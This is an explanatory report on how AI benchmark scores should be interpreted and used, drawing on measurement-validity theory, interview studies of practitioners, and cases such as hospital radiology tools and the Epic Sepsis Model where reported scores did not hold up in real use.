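# Benchmarks and decisions: does documenting how AI benchmark results should be interpreted lead to their correct use?

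## What does a benchmark score mean, and when is it used correctly?

An AI benchmark is a dataset or set of tasks with a scoring rule, which a community shares to compare AI systems. Benchmark developers build and publish it. Model developers, the companies and research groups that build the models under test, often advertise the scores. The scores reach decision-makers, the people and organisations that choose, buy, approve or deploy AI systems, such as a hospital picking a transcription tool or a ministry comparing chatbots. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. NIST also cautions that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

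Researchers advise benchmark developers to publish an interpretation statement. In this part of a benchmark's documentation, the developer states what a score does and does not show (its intended interpretation) and which decisions or purposes it is suited to (its intended use). The best-known version of this advice is based on interviews with practitioners rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show whether such statements lead people to use scores correctly. Answering that question requires a definition of correct use, which depends on how a score is produced.

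### From one answer to a published percentage

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, the ability researchers want to measure. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when an answer equals the stored one. Researchers then use the scores to support a claim about the phenomenon.

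Suppose a university group writes 1,000 multiple-choice questions on public administration. One of them concerns a town where residents can appeal a decision up to 30 days after its date. If a decision is dated 3 March, what is the last day to appeal: (A) 1 April, (B) 2 April, (C) 3 April or (D) 4 April? The group stores B as the reference answer.

A testing program pastes the question into a prompt, adds an instruction to reply with one letter, and sends it to the model. The model returns some text. Another piece of code searches that text for a letter and compares it with the reference answer. B earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A model that replies "the second of April" has the date right and may still get 0, because the code found no letter. The program repeats this for every question and takes the average:

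accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀₀) / 1000

where each s is the mark for one question. With 880 ones and 120 zeros the result is 0.88, and the model developer announces 88%. A leaderboard, a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by users' votes, places the model above a rival with 86%.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but written work such as a letter or a summary has many acceptable versions, so graders need a rubric, a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. The grader is often another language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, covers both formats in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance advises evaluators to check automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It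 also describes a pressure to test whatever a machine can mark easily, which may not be what people want to know.

A benchmark's reference answers can be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a popular set of graduate-level questions. Researchers cited in Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a primer for policymakers and journalists, found that about 30% of the exam's biology and chemistry questions had wrong or unsupportable answers.

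The 1,000 questions are a sample of the questions the group could have written. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). The simplest way to calculate the standard error for generalized accuracy is to divide the standard deviation of the marks by the square root of the number of questions. Here that gives √(0.88 × 0.12) / √1000, or about 0.010, and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 86% to 90%. The rival's score of 86% is at the edge of that interval, so the ranking might change with a new set of questions. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

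### Validity

Psychologists studied whether test scores measure what they are meant to measure long before language models existed. The classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability or property that its makers claim it measures.

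Their main example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs just the coefficient and a description of the study. But if they claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, they also have to address rival explanations. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat at failure. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Together, these results make the ambition explanation look weak and the anxiety explanation fairly strong. The interpretation rests on the whole pattern of findings, including the lack of correlation with some variables, rather than on any single number.

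The same applies to the invented benchmark. Arithmetic is enough to establish that the model got 880 of these questions right. But "the model understands public administration" is a claim about a construct, and a knack for eliminating bad options or prior exposure to the questions could also explain the score.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning of scores, not of the test itself. He named two threats to it. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than that ability affects the scores. It can lower them, as when a science test demands so much reading that poor readers fail it, or raise them, as in Messick's example of a reading-comprehension passage that some pupils already know well. AI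 evaluators call the equivalent problem contamination, where a model trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher than it would on unseen questions.

Individual items in an AI benchmark can also fail to measure the intended construct. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a framework that applies educational testing theory to AI benchmarks, cites an earlier study of tests for stereotyping in which some items contained true facts instead of harmful stereotypes. One item stated that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. A model's preference for this sentence probably has nothing to do with prejudice.

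Most testing specialists now cite the definition of validity in the 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidance of three American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). *The Standards* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular purpose. It rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect, because the same score can be valid for one use and not for another. In one of its examples, a school district tests children before kindergarten and turns away the low scorers. If high scorers do better at kindergarten tasks, the scores are valid as a prediction of readiness. The district may also believe that turning low scorers away is best for the children. That belief needs separate evidence and could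 easily be false, because the low scorers might gain the most from attending.

In 2013, Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* turned this into a working method. Anyone relying on a score writes out the inferences that lead from the test responses to the conclusion, and the assumptions behind them, then assesses how plausible they are. More ambitious claims need more support. An interpretation can be sound even when a use based on it is not, so the use has to be justified separately.

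Some theorists object that the 2014 definition mixes the question of what a score means with the question of whether anyone should act on it. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the joint definition. The dispute matters less to people buying AI systems than to theorists, because buyers have to answer both questions either way.

### Better than another model, or good enough?

People read benchmark scores in two ways. In a relative reading, they conclude only that one model does better than another on the same test. In an absolute reading, they conclude that a model is good enough, or safe enough, for a task.

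School testing has a similar distinction between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores. The textbook chapter *Standardized and other formal assessments* uses the example of a pupil called Alisha. A norm-referenced report compares her performance with that of other students. A criterion-referenced report might show that she mastered 65 percent of the problems designed for her grade.

Comparing two models' scores requires less evidence than interpreting one score on its own. Evaluators still have to mark both models by the same criteria, and the gap has to exceed sampling error. Neither model should have had an advantage from seeing the questions beforehand. If the benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the high scorers, the order at the top carries little information. Even a reliable ranking applies only to that test and may reverse on a different task.

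Interpreting a score in absolute terms requires a link between scores and real-world performance. AERA, APA and NCME ask anyone who claims that a certain score predicts adequate performance to report what levels of performance go with what scores. Random guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test, but a percentage alone doesn't show how far above that a model must score to be fit for a particular job.

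Suppose a policymaker sees that a model scored 88% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and must decide whether to let it draft letters to citizens. The policymaker isn't comparing models, so they have to interpret the score in absolute terms. Kane's method shows where this interpretation fails. The marking has to be right, the score has to hold for other questions of the same kind, and high marks have to reflect knowledge rather than memory of the test. Evidence about MMLU itself can address these three assumptions. It can't show that this knowledge carries over to writing accurate, comprehensible letters, because a multiple-choice test contains no letters. The last assumption, that letters of this quality are acceptable in this office with its staff and checks, is even further from what MMLU measures.

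The policymaker cannot learn from the 88%:

- which questions the model got wrong. The missing 12% may be spread thinly over every subject or concentrated in law.
- whether the model can write at all in the register the office needs, or in the languages its citizens read.
- whether it will stick to the case file and the current local rules, neither of which formed part of the test.
- how serious its mistakes are. Each wrong answer costs the same fraction of a point, whereas a wrong appeal deadline in a letter can cost someone an appeal and a clumsy greeting costs very little.
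- how steady it is from one run to the next. NIST describes two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. Their results on any given question were more consistent in the task about reading small tables than in the one about judging logical arguments. The averages conceal this.
- whether the product on offer runs under the same conditions as the model in the test. Providers may serve a compressed or misconfigured version.
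- how often the office's present letters contain errors, and how many of the model's errors a clerk would catch.

The MMLU score doesn't measure the error rate for letters, which could be higher or lower than 12%. Even a model with a modest score might do well with a good template and the right file. The policymaker has very little evidence yet about letters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that a test for a customer-facing application approximate real usage in its prompts, style of interaction and difficulty. For this office, that would mean testing the model on letters.

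### Correct use

A decision-maker uses a benchmark score correctly when the decision relies on the score only for conclusions that the benchmark's evidence supports. Other parts of the decision can rest on other evidence. Suppose the policymaker uses MMLU to compare the models' general knowledge, then approves one because it did well in a trial on real letters. The approval rests on the trial, and the score is used only for the comparison, which it may be able to support.

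Whether a benchmark score is used correctly depends on the reasoning behind the decision, not on the outcome. Good reasoning can still lead to a bad result. A ministry that deploys a letter-writing model solely because it scored 88% has used the score incorrectly, even if every letter turns out fine.

Using a score correctly is different from following the developer's interpretation statement. Suppose the developer of the public-administration benchmark writes that scores above 85% indicate readiness for government offices, but has never compared scores with office work. An agency that relies on this statement follows the documentation but uses the score incorrectly. If the developer publishes no statement, a careful official can still use the score correctly by reading fifty of the questions and limiting the conclusion to what they cover. A buyer may also interpret a score in a way that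 a sound statement does not cover. AERA, APA and NCME allow this if the user justifies the new interpretation and, where necessary, collects new evidence.

Interpretation statements can still help, because few officials will have time for fifty questions and, as Liu and colleagues argue, people can unintentionally misuse a benchmark or misread its results when developers fail to communicate its intended use. But validity theory offers little help in predicting what readers will do with a statement. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* includes the criticism that the literature has focused on theoretical interpretations and uses, particularly those that test developers intended. A study that counts how many readers follow an interpretation statement measures compliance, which is evidence about correct use only if someone has also checked that the statement is sound.

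## How do people who choose AI systems use benchmark scores?

The best-known advice on interpretation statements comes from *More than Marketing?* (2024), for which Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their jobs or had decided against using them. Participants were comfortable using scores to compare models, but those who worked on products or policy usually wanted other evidence before a model went into use. Interviews and surveys from 2025 and 2026 had similar findings. Nearly all of this research relies on people's own accounts of what they do.

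### Who took part

Hardy and colleagues held the interviews over Zoom in September 2024, and all the participants were in the United States. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewers had a prepared list of questions but could also ask follow-ups. Eight participants worked in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy. They included PhD students, professors, engineers, a chief technology officer, a nurse and a venture capitalist.

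None of the listed job titles is in procurement, and many of the participants built or tested models. The study is therefore better evidence about how engineers choose a model for a product than about how a hospital or ministry buys a finished system.

The researchers approached experts they knew of, asked participants to suggest others, and posted invitations on LinkedIn and X. Sixteen of the 19 participants were men, and only a small fraction had decided against using benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues warn that the sample may not represent benchmark users in general and participants may have described their work flatteringly.

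They analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, which builds a theory from the data instead of testing one chosen beforehand. They picked out 521 passages, mostly single sentences, and labelled them with 85 codes, such as "Model selection based on benchmark results".

### Ruling models out

Hardy and colleagues report that all participants used benchmarks for relative comparisons. One machine learning manager used them to check whether a new version of a model beat the old one, or whether an added feature had helped.

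People used benchmark scores more often to reject models than to choose them. A research scientist at a company said that when scores fell, colleagues looked for a mistake or returned to an earlier approach before a release. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Both examples concern teams developing their own models, not buyers rejecting products. A software developer in the same study had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

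Treating low and high scores differently makes some sense. If a job requires several skills, failing a good test of one of them is enough to rule a model out, but a model that passes may still lack the others. This only works if the benchmark tests something the job requires. Suppose a government office wants a model to draft letters and drops one that scored 86% on a multiple-choice test in favour of one that scored 88%. The rejected model may write better letters without the office ever knowing.

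Using a fixed cut-off is also an absolute reading, because an office that excludes every model scoring below 80% assumes those models can't do the work.

### Is a higher score enough?

The researchers in the study generally counted a higher score as success. One team lead said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. Scores measure almost directly whether a new method does better than an old one on a particular test.

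Product and policy staff had a harder question to answer, because their decisions could affect the public. A policy researcher said that people who inform policy need to understand what models can do in absolute terms. The company research scientist became nervous when colleagues called a model ready to launch based on a benchmark, and recommended trials with test users.

An AI engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A law firm might consider this good or wait for a model that reaches 95%. But if human lawyers score 60%, the models are already doing very well.

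Other participants doubted that the tests measured the right thing. A PhD student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice results did not reflect performance in clinical settings. The chief technology officer's company ran no automated tests because the improvements it cared about were often too subtle for them to detect.

Speech recognition was an exception because its standard metric, word error rate, counts the mistakes in a transcript, which is close to what users of a transcription tool care about. A participant who was happy with the benchmarks still said that ideally speakers of each language would spend a couple of hours trying to break the model.

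Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the study, later described the two readings as a compass and a certificate. A compass shows a development team which direction to go in, while a certificate assures outsiders that a system is ready. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo cites a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but their order stayed almost the same. Someone relying on the old scores would have overestimated the models' accuracy but ranked them almost correctly.

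This supports the participants' preference for relative readings, but Koyejo cautions that rankings can also be unreliable, for instance when some developers train their models for the test more than others. The consequences of a mistake also depend on who is using the benchmark. A product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot, but a regulator often needs standardised evidence before a system is in use.

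### Easy to use, expected, but not very informative

Hardy and colleagues explain their results with a theory of why people adopt new technology. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, which Venkatesh and colleagues published in 2003, names four factors:

- **Effort expectancy** is how easy people expect the technology to be to use. Participants generally found public benchmarks easy to use.
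- **Social influence** is whether people think that others who matter to them expect them to use it. Benchmarks scored highly here, since reviewers ask for them and model developers advertise them.
- **Facilitating conditions** are the technical and organisational support available. Public benchmarks generally came with the necessary infrastructure.
- **Performance expectancy** is whether people believe the technology will help them do their job. Product and policy staff mostly did not believe this of benchmarks.

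The theory helps explain why scores are so common even though many people doubt them. One PhD student said researchers run MMLU and similar tests because everyone else does. This social pressure can lead model developers to publish scores even if customers don't trust them. The venture capitalist compared public benchmarking to propaganda.

The theory fits the interviews, but Hardy and colleagues applied it to answers they had already collected. They did not measure the four factors separately or test whether changing one changes how people use benchmarks. Performance expectancy is also a belief, and it may be mistaken. An official who takes 88% on MMLU as proof that a model writes good letters has high performance expectancy but is using the score incorrectly. If benchmark developers merely persuaded more people that scores are useful, misuse could increase.

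### What the coded passages show

The code table in *More than Marketing?* provides a partial check on the claim that product and policy staff found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. These are the codes that bear most closely on it:

| What the passage describes | Passages |
|---|---|
| A decision made directly on a benchmark result | 10 |
| A result that influenced a decision | 14 |
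| A result that did not influence a decision | 2 |
| Comparing two models in a standardised way | 18 |
| Further training or fine-tuning because of a result | 14 |
| Selecting a model because of a result | 7 |
| Deciding whether to use a model for a use case | 3 |

The ten direct decisions and two cases of no influence are counts of passages, not people or decisions, so they may not contradict each other as they seem to. One participant could account for several of the passages, and a passage can have more than one label (the 521 passages have 971 labels). The table also doesn't separate research from product and policy, so the ten direct decisions could include researchers deciding which method to pursue. Some may have been as minor as a code change.

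Passages about further training are twice as common as passages about selecting a model and almost five times as common as passages about deploying one, which is consistent with scores mainly guiding development. No code records whether a low score ruled a model out or a high score ruled one in, so the table can't confirm that part of the findings. The table does show that benchmarks sometimes determine decisions directly, which readers could overlook because of the study's headline.

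### Where the three recommendations come from

Hardy and colleagues conclude that, to make benchmarks more useful, developers should consider user personas (short descriptions of typical users and their goals) and use cases during design, incorporate feedback from domain experts, and document clearly how results should and should not be interpreted.

The paper introduces this conclusion with the words "We find", but the researchers inferred the recommendations from the interviews and did not test them. They did not build one benchmark with personas and another without, or show participants the same score with and without an interpretation statement.

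The interviews support some of the advice better than the rest. Several participants had worked with experts, so they could speak from experience about what experts contribute, though not about whether buyers make better decisions as a result. The policy researcher, for instance, had set up a system that let experts rewrite the marking rubrics and see how the grades changed.

The case for documentation rests more on what people said they wanted. Participants asked for benchmarks to be clear about their scope and goals, and many wanted a human score for comparison. The interviewers also asked whether people were getting enough context to interpret results. Seventeen passages deal with this, but the code table doesn't separate satisfied answers from dissatisfied ones. People who ask for more context may not read it, or may read it and still choose the model with the highest score.

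Documentation also can't fix the most common complaint among product and policy staff, that public benchmarks test the wrong things. A hospital could learn from an interpretation statement that a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how well a system does clinical work, but it would still need better evidence.

### Researchers who distrust leaderboards

*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews about leaderboards with eight computer science researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and through participants' contacts. Seven of the eight relied mainly on peer recommendations when choosing a language model, and one estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of their usage. Five had little or no previous awareness of leaderboards.

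The researchers describe a paradox in which people distrust leaderboards but keep using them. Seven participants recognised that companies can tune models to do well on fixed tests. Some still used rankings to narrow down which models to try themselves. One called a ranking a "prior", a starting assumption to revise with more evidence.

The paradox is probably less universal than Sadeghi and colleagues suggest. They attribute it to all eight participants in their text, but their chart of themes shows only six expressing this kind of scepticism and only three using leaderboards as a filter. It's also hard to see how people who barely knew about leaderboards could have kept using them. The interviewers showed everyone a short visual guide to different types of leaderboard, so some of the distrust may have been a first reaction.

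All three participants who work in natural language processing, the field that builds many of these benchmarks, said that reviewers expect comparisons with the highest-scoring models, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Several participants settled for a model that was good enough and kept using it across projects.

The study contains some direct evidence that readers struggle to interpret scores. One participant didn't know what the difference between 68% and 72% on MMLU meant. Another, who had never seen a leaderboard before, suggested a user manual explaining how to interpret them. This suggestion is similar to the documentation advice from Hardy and colleagues, and both are untested.

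### How companies say they choose models

Larger studies of companies suggest that public scores matter most when a team draws up a shortlist of models. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who built products on existing language models, in fields including healthcare, law and education. Six of them consulted public benchmarks or leaderboards when first choosing a model, and a seventh used the model-sharing site Hugging Face to narrow the search. None reported running a large test suite such as MMLU to evaluate a product in use, and one described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for this purpose.

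They relied more on people's judgement. Seventeen collected feedback from users, fifteen worked with domain experts, and twelve began with "vibe checks", in which someone tries out the system informally. A vibe check at least tests the actual product, but it's hard to repeat, and only three participants could explain fairly clearly what they did.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or in a pilot. The interviewed teams typically tried the most powerful models they could get and chose between them by how well they did on the team's own task. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models from commercial developers. The other three used open models for reasons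 such as high volumes of work or rules against sharing sensitive data.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agents, and the other five built their own. Pan and colleagues count any curated set of tasks with expected outputs as a benchmark, including a private one. The fifteen teams without benchmarks relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. In the survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation methods said humans checked the outputs. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own professional networks and warn against treating the percentages as estimates for the whole industry.

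Public scores may still have influenced which models these teams tested. A team that wants to try the most powerful models must first decide which those are, and may rely on leaderboards, advertising or colleagues who have read them. An engineer who says the team chose a model through its own tests may not mention, or remember, how it picked which models to test. Interpretation statements might therefore affect the shortlist more than the final choice.

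Organisations that do their own testing may not do it well. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark project that works with companies deploying agents, surveyed 27 AI product companies. It reports that 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products, about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% relied on developers to test as a side task. Van der Maden and colleagues also cite a study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Even well-resourced organisations may have little evidence of their own to compare with an advertised score.

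Smaller buyers may rely more heavily on scores. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), staff at the City of Amsterdam said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the top model. They were predicting their own behaviour, but their answer contrasts with the caution that many engineers describe.

Benchmark developers seldom learn how people use their scores. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of them in industry. Participants often didn't know who was using their benchmarks, or whether anyone was. Such developers have to write interpretation statements without knowing which mistakes readers are making. The industry participants said they didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations, and relied instead on user logs, feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately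 try to make a system misbehave.

### What usage data add

Records of what people download or pay for show their choices without relying on self-descriptions, which can be flattering. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,909 models on Hugging Face. It compared the most popular 10% with the least popular 80% on 31 features, measuring popularity first by monthly downloads and then by likes.

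Longer model cards, the pages that describe each model, had one of the strongest links to popularity. The median card was 451 words long for the most downloaded models and 234 for the less downloaded ones. Fifteen features had at least a small link to popularity, and reporting performance results was not one of them.

This doesn't show that users ignore scores, because Wu and colleagues checked only whether results appeared in a structured data field. They would have missed scores in a card's text, and they didn't examine whether the scores were high or low. The finding on length doesn't show that documentation attracts users either. Well-known companies may write longer cards and attract more downloads for other reasons, and a long card may consist mostly of code examples.

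Download counts are also a poor measure of deliberate choices, because automated software can download the same model repeatedly. On 30 September 2025, the most downloaded text-generation model on Hugging Face was GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, with 11.6 million downloads in 30 days. Sayed and Schuldt (2025) report this figure in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* and warn that downloads may not reflect quality or satisfaction.

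What people say in interviews about how they choose models may not match what they do. Five of the eight researchers in the Waterloo study described cost as a factor in their choices. But on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, models priced 10% lower were used only about 0.5–0.7% more, according to *State of AI* (2026). OpenRouter's customers differ from the researchers in the Waterloo study, and a comparison across models doesn't show what would happen if one model became cheaper. Still, people may misjudge how much cost affects their choices, and they could also misjudge how much benchmark scores do.

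None of these datasets records whether someone saw a score before choosing a model. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest studies that track how exposure to leaderboards affects which models people later choose.

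## What happens when a purchase or deployment rests on a score that does not fit it?

Researchers have documented many scores that didn't carry over to real use. Most of the cases come from medicine, where researchers can check a system against patient records. The scores often come from a developer's own tests instead of a public benchmark, but either way a buyer has to infer from the score how the system will perform in real use.

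### Five tools in a radiology department

In 2019, the radiology department of a major US hospital considered five AI tools for reading medical images. All five had high reported accuracy, but none met expectations when the department tried them. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the process for 11 months for *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021). They observed 31 meetings and interviewed the managers in charge, most of whom also worked as radiologists.

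The managers mainly looked at the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure in radiology. The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a patient who has the disease than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For the brain tumour tool, they used a measure of how well two outlines overlap.

To calculate such a score, developers need reference answers, which they call ground truth. These came from different places:

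| Tool | Reported score | Developer's reference answers | Hospital's reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.99 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Four experts, then a neuroradiologist's revision | One neuroradiologist |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist |
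| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist |

The bone age tool's reported accuracy depends on expert opinion. Radiologists estimate a child's skeletal age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in an atlas. Suppose three radiologists give an average of nine years and six months, and the tool estimates nine years and eight months. The developer counts any answer within 12 months as a match, so this one counts as correct. If the hospital's radiologists use a different atlas and arrive at ten years and ten months, the same answer is 14 months off and counts as wrong. No further test can settle who is right. The score measures agreement with a particular group of experts, and experts often disagree with each other and even with their own earlier readings.

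Lebovitz and colleagues argue that the managers had treated uncertain expert opinions as facts. This argument fits the first three tools better than the two for breast cancer, whose developers had used biopsies or follow-up as reference answers. The hospital's pilot of those two tools had weaker reference answers than the developers' tests, so some of the tools' apparent errors may have been the radiologists' mistakes. One manager said that both the mammogram tool and the radiologists had been wrong in many cases.

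The mammogram tool's advantage over radiologists was also less impressive than it looked. Its AUC was 0.11 higher than theirs, but the radiologists, like the tool, had to judge each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones. In practice, failing to check earlier images counts as malpractice, so the result provided little evidence that the tool would beat radiologists doing their normal work.

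Published articles and regulatory filings often listed the number and experience of the experts who had labelled the images. The managers read these details closely and initially found them reassuring. They began to question the labels only when the pilots went badly, so knowing how a score was produced did not by itself make them interpret it cautiously.

Three of the five tools, those for bone age, brain tumours and chest X-rays, still moved towards possible adoption. This wasn't necessarily a misuse of their scores. The chest tool would only set the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so a false alarm would do little harm. One manager called the existing way of measuring brain tumours "horrible" and thought almost anything would be an improvement. Some other reasons were weaker. For example, managers hoped that the bone age and brain tumour tools would save time, but the pilots hadn't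 measured this.

### One sepsis model, several scores

Unlike most of the radiology tools, the Epic Sepsis Model was already in wide use when outsiders tested it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model repeatedly calculates a risk score for each patient during a stay and alerts staff when the score is high.

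Epic's information sheet for its sepsis model gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis.

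The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to two choices Epic made. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. It also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. If a doctor suspects sepsis and starts treatment at 10:00, an alert at 10:30 may match the eventual diagnosis, but it comes too late to help the doctor detect the condition. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

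Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that matters less to hospitals and patients. Both scores can therefore be accurate. The higher one measures how well the model identifies cases that clinicians recognise and bill for. A hospital buying an early warning system needs the lower one, which measures how well the model warns clinicians in advance.

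The model's results also varied between hospitals and were worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. An average across hospitals could therefore mislead a cancer centre even if Epic had used a better definition.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. This time the developer's score held up fairly well. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the model's AUCs in the four systems were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The new version beat the old one on every measure at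 every site.

Even so, when the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, most alerts were false, and only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A patient with a score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

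Wong and colleagues also report that Epic, the developer, clearly advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if the result of a common blood test isn't available yet. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period without the test. At the University of Michigan, that removed 30% of sepsis cases. The site's AUC of 0.82 fairly describes the model when hospitals use it as Epic recommends, but a reader who sees only the number won't know that it leaves out these patients, whom the hospital also wants to catch.

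A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, but 0.62 when they counted every score the model produced. The first method suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while the second is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

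In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it on their own patients or been switching away from it. But publishing a much lower score didn't lead every hospital to stop using the model.

### From exams to patients

Language models passed medical licensing exams years ago. Exam questions provide all the relevant facts, but a doctor has to gather them by asking questions and ordering tests. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, studied this difference using the records of 2,400 real patients with one of four causes of abdominal pain, such as appendicitis.

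Researchers tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and four models derived from it. Three of the five had matched or beaten ChatGPT on medical exams and similar tests. In a sample of 80 patients, with all the information provided, the models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 percentage points below that of four doctors. The researchers then made three of the models request examinations, laboratory results and scans. Across the full set of patients, accuracy fell from 59–68% to 46–55%.

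Some of the failures were basic. The models had to classify laboratory results as low, normal or high, with the normal range shown beside each result, and Llama 2 recognised only 26.5% of the low ones. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised one model's accuracy on one condition by 7 points and lowered another's by almost 11.

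In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite the study by Hager and colleagues as an example of the evaluation-deployment gap, the difference between performance on a benchmark and in real use. They describe a drop of up to 15% between exams and patient records, but Hager and colleagues measured that drop between two versions of the same test on patient records. An exam score and a diagnosis rate for abdominal pain are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't mean much. No one was using these models to treat the patients, so the study is evidence of what a deployment based on exam scores would have risked.

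Llama 2 is also long out of date. Data protection rules prevented Hager and colleagues from sending the records to outside companies, so they couldn't test GPT-4, which was stronger even then. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 newer models on 333 cases written by clinicians. Each model had to question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. The best models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases. To pass a case, a model also had to ask about every topic and complete every action that the clinicians considered necessary, and no model passed more than 29.4% of cases.

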